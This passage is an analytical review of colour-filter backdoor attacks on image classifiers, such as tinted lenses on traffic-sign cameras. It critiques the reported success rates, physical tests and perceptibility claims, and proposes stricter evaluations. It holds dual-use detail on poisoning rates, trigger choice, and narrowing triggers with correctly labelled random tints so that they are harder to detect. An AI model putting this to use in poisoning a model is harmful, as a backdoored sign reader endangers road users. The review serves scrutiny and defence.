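Besides RGB and LUV, *Appendix for Color Backdoor* covers HSV (hue, saturation and value), LAB (similar to LUV), YCbCr (brightness and two colour differences, used in JPEG) and XYZ (a standard system for measuring colour). The table gives the full results as ASR percentages at 5% poisoning.

| Colour space | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
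|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 90.32 | 92.83 | 99.34 | 93.44 |
| HSV | 94.26 | 93.15 | 96.04 | 91.02 |
| LAB | 97.44 | 96.74 | 97.94 | 93.43 |
| YCbCr | 93.50 | 82.95 | 97.22 | 96.71 |
| XYZ | 99.16 | 97.84 | 96.68 | 98.08 |
| LUV | 97.55 | 96.27 | 99.70 | 98.16 |

XYZ has the highest rate on the two CIFAR datasets and LUV on the other two, but the results for RGB and YCbCr are a reason to treat such rankings with caution. Each YCbCr value is a weighted sum of the RGB values plus a constant, so a uniform shift in one space is also a uniform shift in the other. Apart from clipping, the two searches had the same triggers to choose from. Yet RGB scored almost ten points higher on CIFAR-100, while YCbCr scored three points higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The searches may have started in different regions, and both searching and training involve chance. Jiang and colleagues give one figure for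 each combination, without the spread over repeated runs.

The poisoning rate has a steadier effect. *Color Backdoor* reports the following results for the LUV attack, given as ASR / clean accuracy in per cent.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 90.05 | – / 66.86 | – / 93.33 | – / 71.67 |
| 3% | 93.77 / 89.93 | 93.25 / 66.45 | 95.04 / 93.21 | 96.44 / 70.28 |
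| 5% | 97.55 / 89.77 | 96.27 / 65.86 | 99.70 / 93.36 | 98.16 / 69.11 |
| 8% | 98.45 / 89.45 | 98.51 / 65.77 | 99.43 / 91.55 | 99.01 / 68.75 |
| 10% | 99.03 / 87.61 | 98.84 / 64.03 | 99.89 / 87.60 | 99.17 / 66.53 |

Going from 5% to 10% raises attack success by at most 2.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by nearly six points on GTSRB. Jiang and colleagues chose 5%.

Poisoning a small share of a dataset can greatly enlarge the target class when there are many classes. CIFAR-100, for example, has 50,000 training images, 500 per class. Poisoning 5% of them adds about 2,500 images to the target class, which makes it roughly six times as large as any other. A developer who counted the labels would notice this, however natural the tint looked.

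### What the search adds to a random colour

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the swarm search was worthwhile by comparing it with a genetic algorithm, a grid search (trying regularly spaced values) and random selection. The table shows the ASR in per cent, followed by the search time in hours in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.02 | 83.54 | 91.33 | 87.09 |
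| Particle swarm | 97.55 (1.79) | 96.27 (3.71) | 99.70 (1.81) | 98.16 (3.79) |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.90 (3.22) | 96.41 (6.30) | 98.87 (3.17) | 99.27 (6.89) |
| Grid search | 98.17 (5.33) | 98.01 (10.97) | 99.24 (5.43) | 99.39 (11.68) |

A random colour works most of the time. A swarm search raises the success rate by 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 on CIFAR-100, where it cuts the failure rate from 16.5% to 3.7%. This would matter to an attacker who has only one chance. But the swarm search's main advantage over the other searches is speed. A grid search beat it on three of the four datasets but took about three times as long, though still less than half a day.

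The gap between searched and random colours is also hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues do not state how many random colours they tried or how strong the tints were. If they tried only one per dataset, the gap could be due to chance. If the random tints were fainter than the searched ones, it could be due to tint strength rather than hue. A fairer test would draw many random colours, scale them all to 20 dB and report the spread of results.

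Another experiment suggests that many colours work. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10 with four surrogates and used the resulting colour shifts against three other architectures. The shifts differed between surrogates, but the ASR stayed between 97.03% and 98.07%. In the traffic-sign paper, they tried three real lenses, concluded that "most color filter lenses can serve as backdoor triggers", and described their genetic algorithm as just one way to automate the choice. A defender therefore cannot draw up a short list of dangerous colours.

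Jiang and colleagues also credit the search with making the trigger robust to image processing. However, their score includes no processed images, and they did not test random shifts under the same processing. The robustness may come from the shift being uniform, in which case a random colour would also be robust.

The best colour may depend on the target class. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) studied this in *Color Matters* using federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and some may be malicious. The model sorted portraits by hair colour, and the triggers were black or white masks and sunglasses. With the object, its position and the amount of poisoning held constant, white triggers worked better when the target class was blond hair, and black ones when it was black hair. A yellowish filter might likewise work better when the target class contains mostly yellow objects.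 The experiments in *Color Backdoor* do not show whether this happens, because they always use the first class of each dataset as the target.

### Whether people notice the tint

Jiang and colleagues call the difference "imperceptible to the defender who has no knowledge of the original image". Gong and colleagues state in their abstract that filtered samples are "unnoticeable to humans", without describing how they established this. The evidence for *Color Backdoor* is the similarity limits and a few sample pictures. Neither the conference paper nor the journal version reports a test with human judges. The traffic-sign paper doesn't report one either, and it gives no similarity scores.

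Similarity scores are a poor substitute for judges because they compare an image with its original, which the inspector is assumed not to have. Random noise with an RMS of 0.1 scores the same 20 dB as a warm tint, but the noisy picture looks damaged, while the tinted one might pass for a photograph taken in the evening. As *TOP* (2021) points out, photo filters typically change an image greatly by any of the usual measures of pixel difference, and people post filtered pictures every day.

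Someone who does have the original would probably see the difference. The orange shift of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 from the previous section has a PSNR of 22.1 dB, so it is within the limit. On a mid-grey surface, it changes the colour by about 14 units in LUV, not counting the change in lightness. *Temporal dynamics of daylight perception* reports that people detected a change towards warmer light at about 4 units on a plain white surface, and cites an earlier experiment in which people needed about 8.5 units in detailed scenes. Observers in these experiments compared real lights with a reference light, so the thresholds apply only roughly to photographs on a screen.

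Colour-blind inspectors may not do much worse. In *Robust colour constancy in red-green dichromats*, observers looked at images of natural scenes under changing daylight. The smallest yellowish change that people with normal colour vision noticed was about 26 reciprocal megakelvins (a unit for the colour of light), equivalent to daylight shifting from 6,500 kelvin to about 5,570. The thresholds of red-green colour-blind observers were only about 10 reciprocal megakelvins higher.

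A tint is harder to spot without the original picture, because the eye adapts to the overall colour of a scene and an inspector cannot know what colour the light was when the picture was taken. Adaptation does not hide every colour change, though. *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* calculated how a change of daylight affects 50 natural scenes for an observer who has adapted to it. In 60% to 68% of the scenes, depending on the colour measure, at least 5% of the colour differences were still large enough to detect. However, these are differences between two views of the same scene, and an inspector with a single tinted picture has only one.

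Someone inspecting a training set can compare many images. All the poisoned samples have the same tint and the same label, so in the earlier example a third of the images in the "speed limit" folder would have an orange cast that the genuine ones lack. An identical cast across 500 photographs in one folder is much more noticeable than a single warm photograph. For a public dataset such as CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, the inspector can also download a clean copy and compare the files. The argument that the defender lacks the original therefore holds best for a single image that arrives after training.

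Other backdoor research has used human judges. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants looked at 200 groups of five images per dataset and tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group. Although they had been told what backdoor triggers typically look like, they missed the poisoned image almost as often as they would have by guessing (80%). The same test would suit tinted images, but it should also have participants look through a whole class at once, because a repeated tint would be easiest to see that way.

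## Whether a coloured filter works through a real camera

A colour trigger that a network learns easily from edited image files may still fail when a camera takes the picture. Three papers have tested colour triggers with real equipment and report attack success rates (ASR) from just over 84% to more than 98%. They describe these tests only briefly, and none reports what happens when the colour of the light changes, which is probably the hardest condition for a colour trigger.

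### Why triggers fail in photographs

Most early research used identical triggers in the training and test images. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tested what happens when the two differ. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner as the trigger. The ASR was 100% with the square in its original place, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey from its training value of 128 quickly weakened the attack, while lightening it made little difference.

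Distance, viewing angle and light change a physical trigger in similar ways. Li and colleagues imitated a change of distance by shrinking each test image by four pixels and padding the edges, and the attack success rate on a VGG-19 network fell from 100% to 1.6%. They also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary attack failed on the photographs they show, but there are only a few and the paper gives no success rate.

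In *Trembling triggers* (2020), Pasquini and Böhme studied a larger square trigger on a face-recognition network with 2,622 identities. They altered the trigger before blending it into the picture and left the face unchanged. The attack weakened most when they misplaced the trigger or covered part of it. Shrinking the trigger did more harm than enlarging it, and sharpening it hardly mattered. Saving the finished picture as a JPEG had a small effect. Unlike Li and colleagues, they found that brightening and darkening the trigger had similar effects. Neither result therefore gives a general rule for how far a trigger's colour can drift before the backdoor stops responding.

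### Training on simulated physical conditions

To remedy the weakness they had found, Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned samples during training, so that the trigger appeared in many positions and sizes. This raised the attack success rate on shrunken test images from 1.6% back to 100%, and the attack then also worked on the printed and photographed images.

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to more conditions. In each round of training, they altered each poisoned sample with 50% probability to imitate camera noise or a change in distance, viewing angle, rotation or brightness. They tested the method on a network trained to recognise 100 people. An attacker stuck a black square, 6 cm wide, to their forehead and was photographed in both easy and difficult conditions. Xue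 and colleagues took 20 photographs per setting and repeated the experiment five times, each time with a different person as the target class.

| Conditions | Ordinary training: average ASR (range) | Simulated conditions: average ASR (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% (75–100%) | 99% (95–100%) |
| Difficult | 5% (0–25%) | 78% (65–90%) |

A black triangle and a pair of glasses gave similar results. In difficult conditions, the success rate rose from 11% to 82% for the triangle and from 9% to 79% for the glasses. The gap between the two rows under ordinary training shows that physical tests can mislead, because an attack that works 91% of the time in easy photographs can be almost useless in difficult ones. Xue and colleagues criticise Wenger and colleagues' experiments with physical objects for this reason. The people in those photographs faced the camera at a suitable distance, and the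 triggers looked much the same in training and testing.

Xue and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who only poisons data, but their method alters the poisoned samples again in every round of training, which a data supplier cannot do. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang and colleagues object that such training does not protect a trigger against changes the attacker failed to consider. This objection also applies to colour triggers, because the five simulated changes include brightness but not the colour of the light or the camera's white balance.

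### What a whole-image tint avoids and what it adds

A filter over the lens avoids most of the problems that affect stickers. It covers the whole picture, so its position can't vary and nothing in the scene can hide it. It also tints a distant sign as strongly as a near one. Rotating or shrinking a uniformly tinted picture doesn't change the tint.

Experiments on edited files support this. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* reports that shrinking and padding the CIFAR-100 test images lowered the ASR of the colour shift only from 96.27% to 92.15%. The same edit lowered the ASR of a faint pattern of pixel changes from 99.03% to 3.14%, although such a pattern can also cover the whole picture. The colour shift probably survives because it is uniform, whereas a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel depends on position.

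Compression does little harm to a colour shift for a similar reason. JPEG usually stores the average colour of each 8-by-8-pixel block more accurately than its detail. In the same experiments, compression left the colour shift at 95.39% but cut the BadNets patch to 25.32% and an Instagram filter to 31.87%. JPEG had only a small effect in *Trembling triggers*, perhaps because the CIFAR-100 images here are only 32 pixels wide and the compression was strong enough to lower clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

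However, a colour trigger depends on everything else that affects colour. Suppose the camera's white balance is fixed and the filter is the orange one from earlier, with gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for red, green and blue. A grey wall in direct sun then has 2.25 times as much red as blue. Suppose also that, compared with direct sun, open shade has 0.8 times as much red, 1.3 times as much blue and the same green, while evening light has 1.2 times as much red and 0.7 times as much blue.

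| Light | Red divided by blue, no filter | Red divided by blue, orange filter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sun | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Open shade | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| Evening | 1.71 | 3.86 |

The wall looks more orange in the evening without the filter than in the shade with it. A network that relied on this ratio alone would therefore miss some filtered pictures or respond to some unfiltered ones. Automatic white balance reduces the variation between sun, shade and evening, but it also removes much of the filter's tint. Stickers are less affected by lighting and white balance, because a network can also recognise them by their shape and contrast with the surface around them.

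### The three tests with real equipment

In the abstract of *Kaleidoscope*, Gong and colleagues report an attack success rate above 84% for their physical attack when they varied the brightness of the light and the camera angle. They don't say there whether 84% is the average or the worst result, how many photographs they took or which camera they used.

Changes in light intensity and shooting angle are not especially demanding tests for a filter on the lens. Automatic exposure largely offsets a change in intensity, at least until the picture becomes noisy or clips. A new angle changes the view of the object, but the filter moves with the camera and tints the picture much as before. An ASR of 84% under these conditions therefore does not show how well the filter would work after a change from sunlight to shade or from daylight to lamps.

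*Appendix for Color Backdoor* describes its physical test in a single paragraph. Jiang and colleagues shone an iPhone 13 flashlight on objects and trained a ResNet-34 network on ImageNet with this light as the trigger. They report an attack success rate above 98% and show one object with and without the light. They do not give the number of objects or photographs, the distance, the room lighting or the camera. They also do not say whether the poisoned training images were photographs taken under the flashlight or edited files.

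With edited test images, the colour shift reached 98.16% on the same dataset and network. The physical test scored almost as high, so it was probably an easy one. It is also weak evidence for filters because it used a flashlight, which lights nearby objects much more strongly than the background and produces highlights and shadows. The network could have learned any of these features instead of the colour.

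The largest set of results comes from the traffic-sign paper. Jiang and colleagues placed three coloured lenses in front of a camera and tested two networks on each of two datasets. The table compares the ASR (%) for the lenses with the ASR for simulated shifts.

| Dataset and network | Simulated shift | Lens 1 | Lens 2 | Lens 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSRD, ResNet50 | 98.78 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
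| TSRD, VGG16 | 97.65 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 98.43 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 96.52 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 94.6 |

All twelve lens results are about 2 to 7 percentage points lower than the simulated ones, a small loss given how poorly a constant shift imitates a real filter. These results are the best evidence so far that a coloured lens can activate a backdoor, but Jiang and colleagues give few details of how they obtained them. For the other attack in the paper, which uses chipped paint as the trigger, they took 1,000 pictures of 10 real signs. They do not say how many signs or pictures they used for the lenses. They also do not explain how they found signs to match both the German and the Chinese dataset.

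The table of physical results also seems to contain a copying error. It lists the same four clean accuracies, in the same order, for ResNet50 on TSRD and VGG16 on GTSRB: 91.40% for chipped paint and 91.08%, 90.81% and 90.75% for the three lenses. Two different networks tested on different datasets are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on all four values.

The repeated values are close to the simulated clean accuracies for ResNet50 on TSRD, which were 91.74% with chipped paint and 91.56% with the colour shift. The simulated figures for VGG16 on GTSRB were higher, at 93.53% and 92.79%, so the repeated values are probably wrong for that pair. The error may not affect the attack success rates, most of which differ between the two pairs, but the GTSRB results for VGG16 deserve less weight until somebody corrects the table.

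### What the tests leave out

How to interpret a camera test depends on whether the model was trained for the lens being tested. In the traffic-sign paper, Jiang and colleagues made their poisoned samples by adding a colour shift to existing images, but they do not explain how they matched the shifts to the lenses. If they measured each lens first and trained a model for it, the test shows that a network can recognise a lens it was prepared for. If they used one model for all three lenses, it responded to colours it was not meant to respond to, since they had also trained it to ignore other filters. Clean accuracy differs from lens to lens, which suggests separate models, but they may instead have measured accuracy through each lens, on signs that the attack was not supposed to affect.

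None of the three papers reports results from more than one camera, although cameras process colour differently. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack on untampered models that fooled a classifier when one camera's image processor produced the picture, but not when other processors did. Hu and Shi (2022) state in *Adversarial Color Film* that changing the camera did not affect their coloured-film attack, but they give no figures. Since researchers have reported both outcomes, a result from one unnamed camera does not show whether a filter would work through others.

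The three papers also do not report whether white balance was automatic or fixed, so readers cannot tell whether the tint remained after the camera's correction or was never corrected. They report no tests in different kinds of weather either. The clean data also covers a narrow range of conditions. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) report that they took the GTSRB images from about ten hours of video, recorded with one camera in the daytime in March, October and November. The images include no signs lit by headlights or street lamps, so the clean accuracy on this dataset of a network trained on it does not show how the network would behave at night.

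Distance affects a lens attack less than it affects a sticker, but it still matters. A distant sign may be only 15 pixels wide in GTSRB, and in a picture that small, noise and compression can make up much of the network's input. In a vehicle, a program called an object detector has to find the sign in the full camera picture before the classifier can label it. If the filter causes the detector to miss the sign, the classifier never receives the sign's image, so the backdoor can't be triggered. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier backdoor attacks on object detectors for lacking physical validation, and none of the three colour tests reports including a detector.

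A moving car also takes many pictures of each sign. Suppose the attack succeeds on 93% of the pictures and the software takes a majority vote over 30 pictures of each sign. If the failures are scattered evenly, the car will misread almost every sign. If they are concentrated on a few signs, it will read about 7% of the signs correctly. An ASR counted over single pictures is 93% in both cases.

### A thousand photographs of ten signs

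Photographs of the same sign resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than a photograph of a new sign. When Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB, they kept 30 images of each sign, because a car that passes slowly records many "nearly identical images". They also put all the images of one sign into the same part of the dataset. At their frame rate of 25 pictures a second, a camera takes 1,000 pictures in 40 seconds.

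Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a formula for clustered samples. If there are n photographs in total, m of each sign, the number of independent scenes that would give an equally precise result is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results for the same sign. It is 0 if success on one photograph doesn't help predict success on another of the same sign, and 1 if the attack always succeeds or always fails on a given sign. The table applies the formula to 1,000 photographs of 10 signs, 100 of each, with a measured ASR of 93%. The last column is a rough 95% margin of error.

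| ρ | Equivalent independent scenes | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±1.6 |
| 0.1 | 92 | ±5.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | ±11 |
| 1 | 10 | ±16 |

(The larger margins are only indicative, since an ASR cannot exceed 100%.)

Nobody has published ρ for a colour trigger. It is unlikely to be zero, because photographs of the same sign share its colours and background, and often the lighting. If ρ is 0.5, taking 1,000 photographs of each sign instead of 100 would leave the equivalent number at 20. Taking five photographs of each of 60 signs, 300 in total, would raise it to 100.

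If the lens tests also used 10 signs, one sign on which the trigger always failed would lower the ASR by 10 points. The twelve lens results span only 5.7 points, from 90.5% to 96.2%, so they can't be used to rank the lenses or the networks. The edited test images have the same problem to a lesser degree, since 12,500 GTSRB images at 30 per sign show only about 420 signs.

### What a filter does to an untampered model

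A coloured filter can cause errors without any backdoor. Hu and Shi measured this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 27 simulated colour films. A magenta film lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 network the most, from about 86% to 49%. They also printed real films and placed them in front of an iPhone 6s. The films changed the network's label in 81% of 26 indoor cases and 87% of 105 outdoor ones. These two figures are not comparable with the ASR of a backdoor, because Hu and Shi searched for an effective film for each picture and counted any wrong label as a success.

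Milder colour errors also lower classifiers' accuracy. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, altered the ImageNet validation images to look as if a camera had applied the wrong white balance, using five colour temperatures and two processing styles. The accuracy of six standard networks fell by 10 to 11 percentage points on average over these versions.

Such errors would usually be spread over many classes, so they alone are unlikely to explain an ASR above 90%. But they can favour one class. When Hu and Shi put a blue film over a picture of a mud turtle, the network labelled it a jellyfish, and they note that most jellyfish in ImageNet's training pictures have a blue background. An attacker who chose jellyfish as the target class and blue as the trigger would get some successes even on a network without a backdoor.

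Testing an untampered model also matters in practice, because anyone who can fix a film to a car's camera may be able to cause misreadings without poisoning any data. A backdoor lets the attacker choose which wrong label appears, and perhaps use a paler filter. To demonstrate these advantages, a physical test needs four measurements on the same scenes.

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
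|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Normal accuracy | Accuracy, and share of images assigned to the target class |
| Backdoored | Clean accuracy | ASR, and accuracy on signs the attack should not affect |

If an untampered model assigns 5% of the filtered signs to the target class and the backdoored model assigns 93%, the backdoor accounts for 88 of the 93 percentage points. None of the three papers gives an untampered model's figure in its account of the physical test.

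### The minimum for a convincing test

The four measurements are convincing only if the scenes are varied enough. A report should give the number of separate signs or objects and the results for each, and calculate its margin of error from the number of signs. For the reasons above, about 60 signs with a few photographs each would be a reasonable start. For road signs, the report should also include video of a car approaching each sign, with a detector in place, and count both the signs and the frames that the system misreads.

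Testers should photograph every scene with at least two cameras, using both automatic and fixed white balance on each. The scenes need light of different colours, such as sun, shade, dusk and street lamps, and some should include rain or fog. Testers can use Afifi and Brown's simulated white-balance errors to find likely weak points before they go outside, though simulation cannot replace the photographs.

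The report should identify the filter and give its transmission at each wavelength, so that other researchers can obtain a similar one. It should also say whether the poisoned samples were edited files or photographs and, if they were photographs, whether the test pictures were taken with the same filter and camera. A stronger test would use a second filter of the same model and a camera not used to prepare the attack. Abbasi and colleagues add that an evaluation should cover how visible a trigger is and how well it survives real image processing, because making a trigger less visible often makes it more fragile. For a filter, that means asking people to judge photographs taken through it, since a deep orange filter might pass every other test and still be obvious to viewers.

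Finally, the testers should train several backdoored models with different target classes and publish the spread of results. Xue and colleagues did this with five runs. In difficult conditions, the success rate of even their improved attack ranged from 65% to 90%, which a single run would not have shown.

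## Whether other colours also set off the backdoor

An attacker who uses a coloured filter as a trigger wants the model to misread signs only when the filter is on the lens. If something else, such as a sunset, sets off the backdoor, this is called accidental activation. It can harm people the attacker did not intend to target. It can also expose the attack, because an owner whose car misreads stop signs every evening will probably have it checked.

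The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, distinguishes inputs that contain a near-copy of the trigger from "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but still get a different output from a backdoored model than from a clean one. This distinction is less clear for colour, because a picture taken at sunset without a filter may have colours close to those of a picture taken through an orange filter.

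A colour trigger is prone to accidental matches because a uniform tint consists of only three numbers. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels is defined by 27 numbers, and an ordinary scene is very unlikely to contain the right ones in the right place. Everyday conditions often change the overall colour of a picture. Low sun reddens a scene, sodium street lamps turn it orange, tinted glass often adds green or brown, and a cheap camera with poor white balance can leave almost any colour cast.

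### Random filters and the lens backdoor

In their traffic-sign attack, Jiang and colleagues require that random filters not activate the backdoor, so they add training images with random tints and correct labels. These images make up 5% of the training set, the same share as the poisoned samples. To test the effect of these images, they compare ResNet50 networks trained with and without them. All results are for simulated filters.

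| Dataset | Correctly labelled random tints | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, intended filter (%) | ASR, random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSRD | No | 89.95 | 99.46 | 75.65 |
| TSRD | Yes | 91.56 | 98.78 | 0.02 |
| GTSRB | No | 92.04 | 98.70 | 82.21 |
| GTSRB | Yes | 93.44 | 98.43 | 0.07 |

Without the extra images, the networks had mostly learned to respond to any tint. The extra images lowered the success rate of the intended filter by less than one percentage point. They also raised clean accuracy, perhaps because training on signs in many colours helps a network recognise them.

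The smallest figures may be percentages or fractions. The other numbers in that column are percentages, which suggests that 0.02 means 0.02%. But the same column gives 0.01 for the paper's chipped-paint trigger on TSRD, and a single activation rounds to 0.01% only if there are more than 6,600 tests. The whole dataset has 6,164 images, so Jiang and colleagues may have tried several random patterns on each image. Otherwise the small figures may be fractions, in which case random filters activated the backdoor 2% of the time on TSRD and 7% on GTSRB. That would still be a large improvement, but the trigger would be much less precise.

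### How correctly labelled tints narrow the trigger

A simplified example with only the red and blue channels shows why the extra images work. Each tint is a point in a square, with the red shift on one axis and the blue shift on the other, both between 0 and 0.15. The trigger is at (0.10, 0.05) and an untinted picture is at (0, 0). The example assumes that the network treats each new picture like the training images with the closest tint.

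| Correctly labelled training images | Share of the square that activates the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Untinted only | 83% |
| Untinted, plus four tints 0.04 from the trigger | 7% |
| Untinted, plus four tints 0.02 from the trigger | 2% |

When the trigger is compared only with untinted pictures, any tint closer to the trigger than to (0, 0) sets off the backdoor. The four added tints, which have 0.04 more or less red or 0.04 more or less blue than the trigger, confine activation to a small square around the trigger. Halving their distance from it cuts the square's area to a quarter.

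Real networks do not follow such a simple rule, but its result for the first case is plausible. With all three channels and the earlier orange shift of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, 81% of possible tints would activate the backdoor if all the correctly labelled images were untinted. Jiang and colleagues measured 76% and 82% with their own triggers.

In the example, tints far from the trigger do little to narrow the range of colours that set off the backdoor. The extra images also train the network to ignore only the kinds of change they contain, which are uniform colour shifts. Evening light instead scales the colour channels, and a street lamp lights some parts of a scene more than others. Jiang and colleagues report no test with sunsets, street lamps or tinted glass. Real photographs taken at dusk, with correct labels, would narrow the range in the same way, but GTSRB contains only daytime pictures.

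### Whether one model was both effective and precise

Jiang and colleagues report success rates above 90% with real lenses and almost no activation by random filters, but these results come from different tests. The random-filter test was an ablation on edited images, using networks with the same clean accuracies and success rates as those in the main digital experiment. The lens experiments, which probably used a separate model for each lens, include no results for random filters.

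A rough calculation suggests that a single model would have had difficulty achieving both. If the random shifts were spread evenly over the permitted range of 0 to 0.15 per channel, and the backdoor responds to every shift within a certain distance of the trigger, an activation rate of 0.07% implies a distance of about 0.008, or two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. If the trigger is in a corner of the range, the distance is about four steps. The orange filter in the earlier example lowered the blue value of an orange-brown pixel by 22 steps and that of a nearly white one by 83. A backdoor with a tolerance of two to four steps seems unlikely to respond reliably to such an uneven change.

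If the figure means 7%, the distance is about ten steps, which is easier to reconcile with the lens results. The backdoor might also respond to real filters in ways that tests with uniform shifts cannot predict, since none of the extra training images trained it to ignore real filters.

Testing every model with every lens would show whether the attack is effective and precise. Three lenses and three models give nine success rates, and a precise attack would have high rates only in the three cases where the lens matches the model.

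### The cost of a narrow trigger

According to the TrojAI report, the more variation a trigger tolerates, the more inputs can activate the backdoor. A filter trigger has to tolerate every kind of light in which the attacker wants it to work. In the earlier example of a grey wall, a backdoor that responds whenever red is at least 1.38 times blue works behind the orange filter in shade, sun and evening light, but it also responds to the unfiltered wall in evening light. Raising the threshold to 2 prevents that false activation, but the filter then no longer triggers the backdoor in shade.

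Taking green into account helps only a little. The wall has 1.2 times as much red as green both on an unfiltered evening and when seen through the filter in the shade. Only the ratio of blue to green differs, at 0.70 in the evening and 0.87 through the filter, and a small error in white balance could remove that difference.

A broad trigger is also easier for a defender to find, since a test with a few assorted filters may set it off. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured the breadth of digital triggers with a score called "exclusivity", which is based on the largest change to a trigger that still activates the backdoor. A score near 0% means that heavily altered versions work, and 100% means that only the exact trigger does. An ordinary patch trigger on CIFAR-10 scored 0%. Adding correctly labelled training images with imperfect copies of the patch raised the score to between 84%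 and 87%, and several defences that search for an approximate trigger then failed. The score was higher when the copies were closer to the real patch.

The same treatment did much less for a faint picture blended over the whole image, whose score rose only from 1% to between 16% and 20%. A tint also covers the whole image, so this result gives some reason to doubt that random tints could make a colour trigger almost perfectly exact. However, Qiu and colleagues searched for the most extreme version of the trigger that still worked, while Jiang and colleagues averaged over random filters. A backdoor can score well on that average and still respond to a few very different colours.

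Narrow triggers can withstand some kinds of disturbance. When Qiu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images, the success rate of the narrowed patch fell from 99.98% to 90.54%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%. But noise changes each pixel independently and mostly averages out over a picture. A change of light shifts all the pixels in the same direction, and a narrow colour trigger would tolerate that kind of change least.

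Even if random filters rarely set off the backdoor, other triggers may exist. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched backdoored networks for patterns that differed from the original trigger but shifted the network's internal features in the same direction. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of guessing, the new patterns still worked more than 90% of the time. The search used the network's gradients to adjust the pixels of each image, so a sunset is very unlikely to produce such a pattern. The results therefore show what an attacker could find deliberately, but provide little evidence about how often the backdoor would be triggered by accident.

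### Triggers that differ between training and use

Patch triggers can fail when they move or shrink, but Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) show in *Lilith* that a backdoor can still work when the trigger changes. They poisoned training sets with a single digital pattern, then tested the networks with related patterns that had not appeared in training. Across five datasets, five network architectures and three poisoning rates, the unseen patterns succeeded at least 90% of the time on average, and at most 5.4 percentage points less often than the original.

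The most informative experiment compares several ways of choosing the unseen patterns. It used a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning.

| Pattern in use | ASR |
|---|---|
| The training pattern | 99.5% |
| Variants from a program trained to preserve the original's effect | 97.1% |
| Random variants, screened for a similar effect inside a surrogate network | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread variants within a fixed limit | 91.4% |
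| Random variants of the same general type | 75.0% |
| Patterns outside that type | 10.1% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a variant works if the network represents it internally much as it represents the original, whether or not the two look alike. The results for the screened variants support this, but the evenly spread variants worked almost as well without screening, so staying close to the original may explain part of the effect.

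The last figure may be too high. A pattern with no effect should score close to 0%, but it would score about 10% if Feng and colleagues counted images of the target class, which their formula excludes. In that case, patterns of another type almost never worked, and the 75.0% for random variants should be about 72%.

*Lilith* does not test colour filters, and Feng and colleagues designed the training pattern so that related patterns would also set off the backdoor. Most of the other attacks they tested lost more of their effectiveness when the pattern changed. For colour, the experiment mainly suggests that visual similarity is a poor guide to which other colours will work. Two shades of orange that look alike to a person could affect a network differently, and an orange and a pink could affect it in the same way.

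Physical objects raise the same problem, because no two photographs show them in the same way. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, argue that a physical backdoor therefore has to generalise beyond a memorised pattern. They tested sunglasses and a fake beard as triggers on a network that recognises 100 people, and a tennis ball and a phone on one that recognises 46 kinds of animal. Each attack used about 30 poisoned images, under 0.3% of the training set. The table gives success rates on photographs of the real objects, averaged over three runs, after fine-tuning all the weights of a pre-trained network.

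| Trigger | Wrong labels, digital picture of the object | Wrong labels, photographs of the object | Correct labels, object not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The last column shows results for the clean-label attack, which makes faint changes to pictures of the target class so that the network learns features of an object it is never shown. This attack matched or nearly matched the results from mislabelled photographs, but half of the test photographs were also used to create the poisoned samples, which may have inflated its results. The weak results for digital pictures are relevant to colour filters because Jiang and colleagues also made their poisoned samples by editing files. A tint is much simpler to imitate than a tennis ball, though, and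 their lenses worked almost as well as simulated filters.

Dao and colleagues do not report how often similar objects activated the backdoor, but an earlier version of the study did. For each trigger, the researchers chose three similar objects that differed from it in, for example, size, shape or colour. Objects similar to the fake beard activated the backdoor in 50.8% of the photographs, but those similar to the sunglasses only in 0.7%. The choice of objects was subjective, so these rates do not show that sunglasses are generally the more precise trigger.

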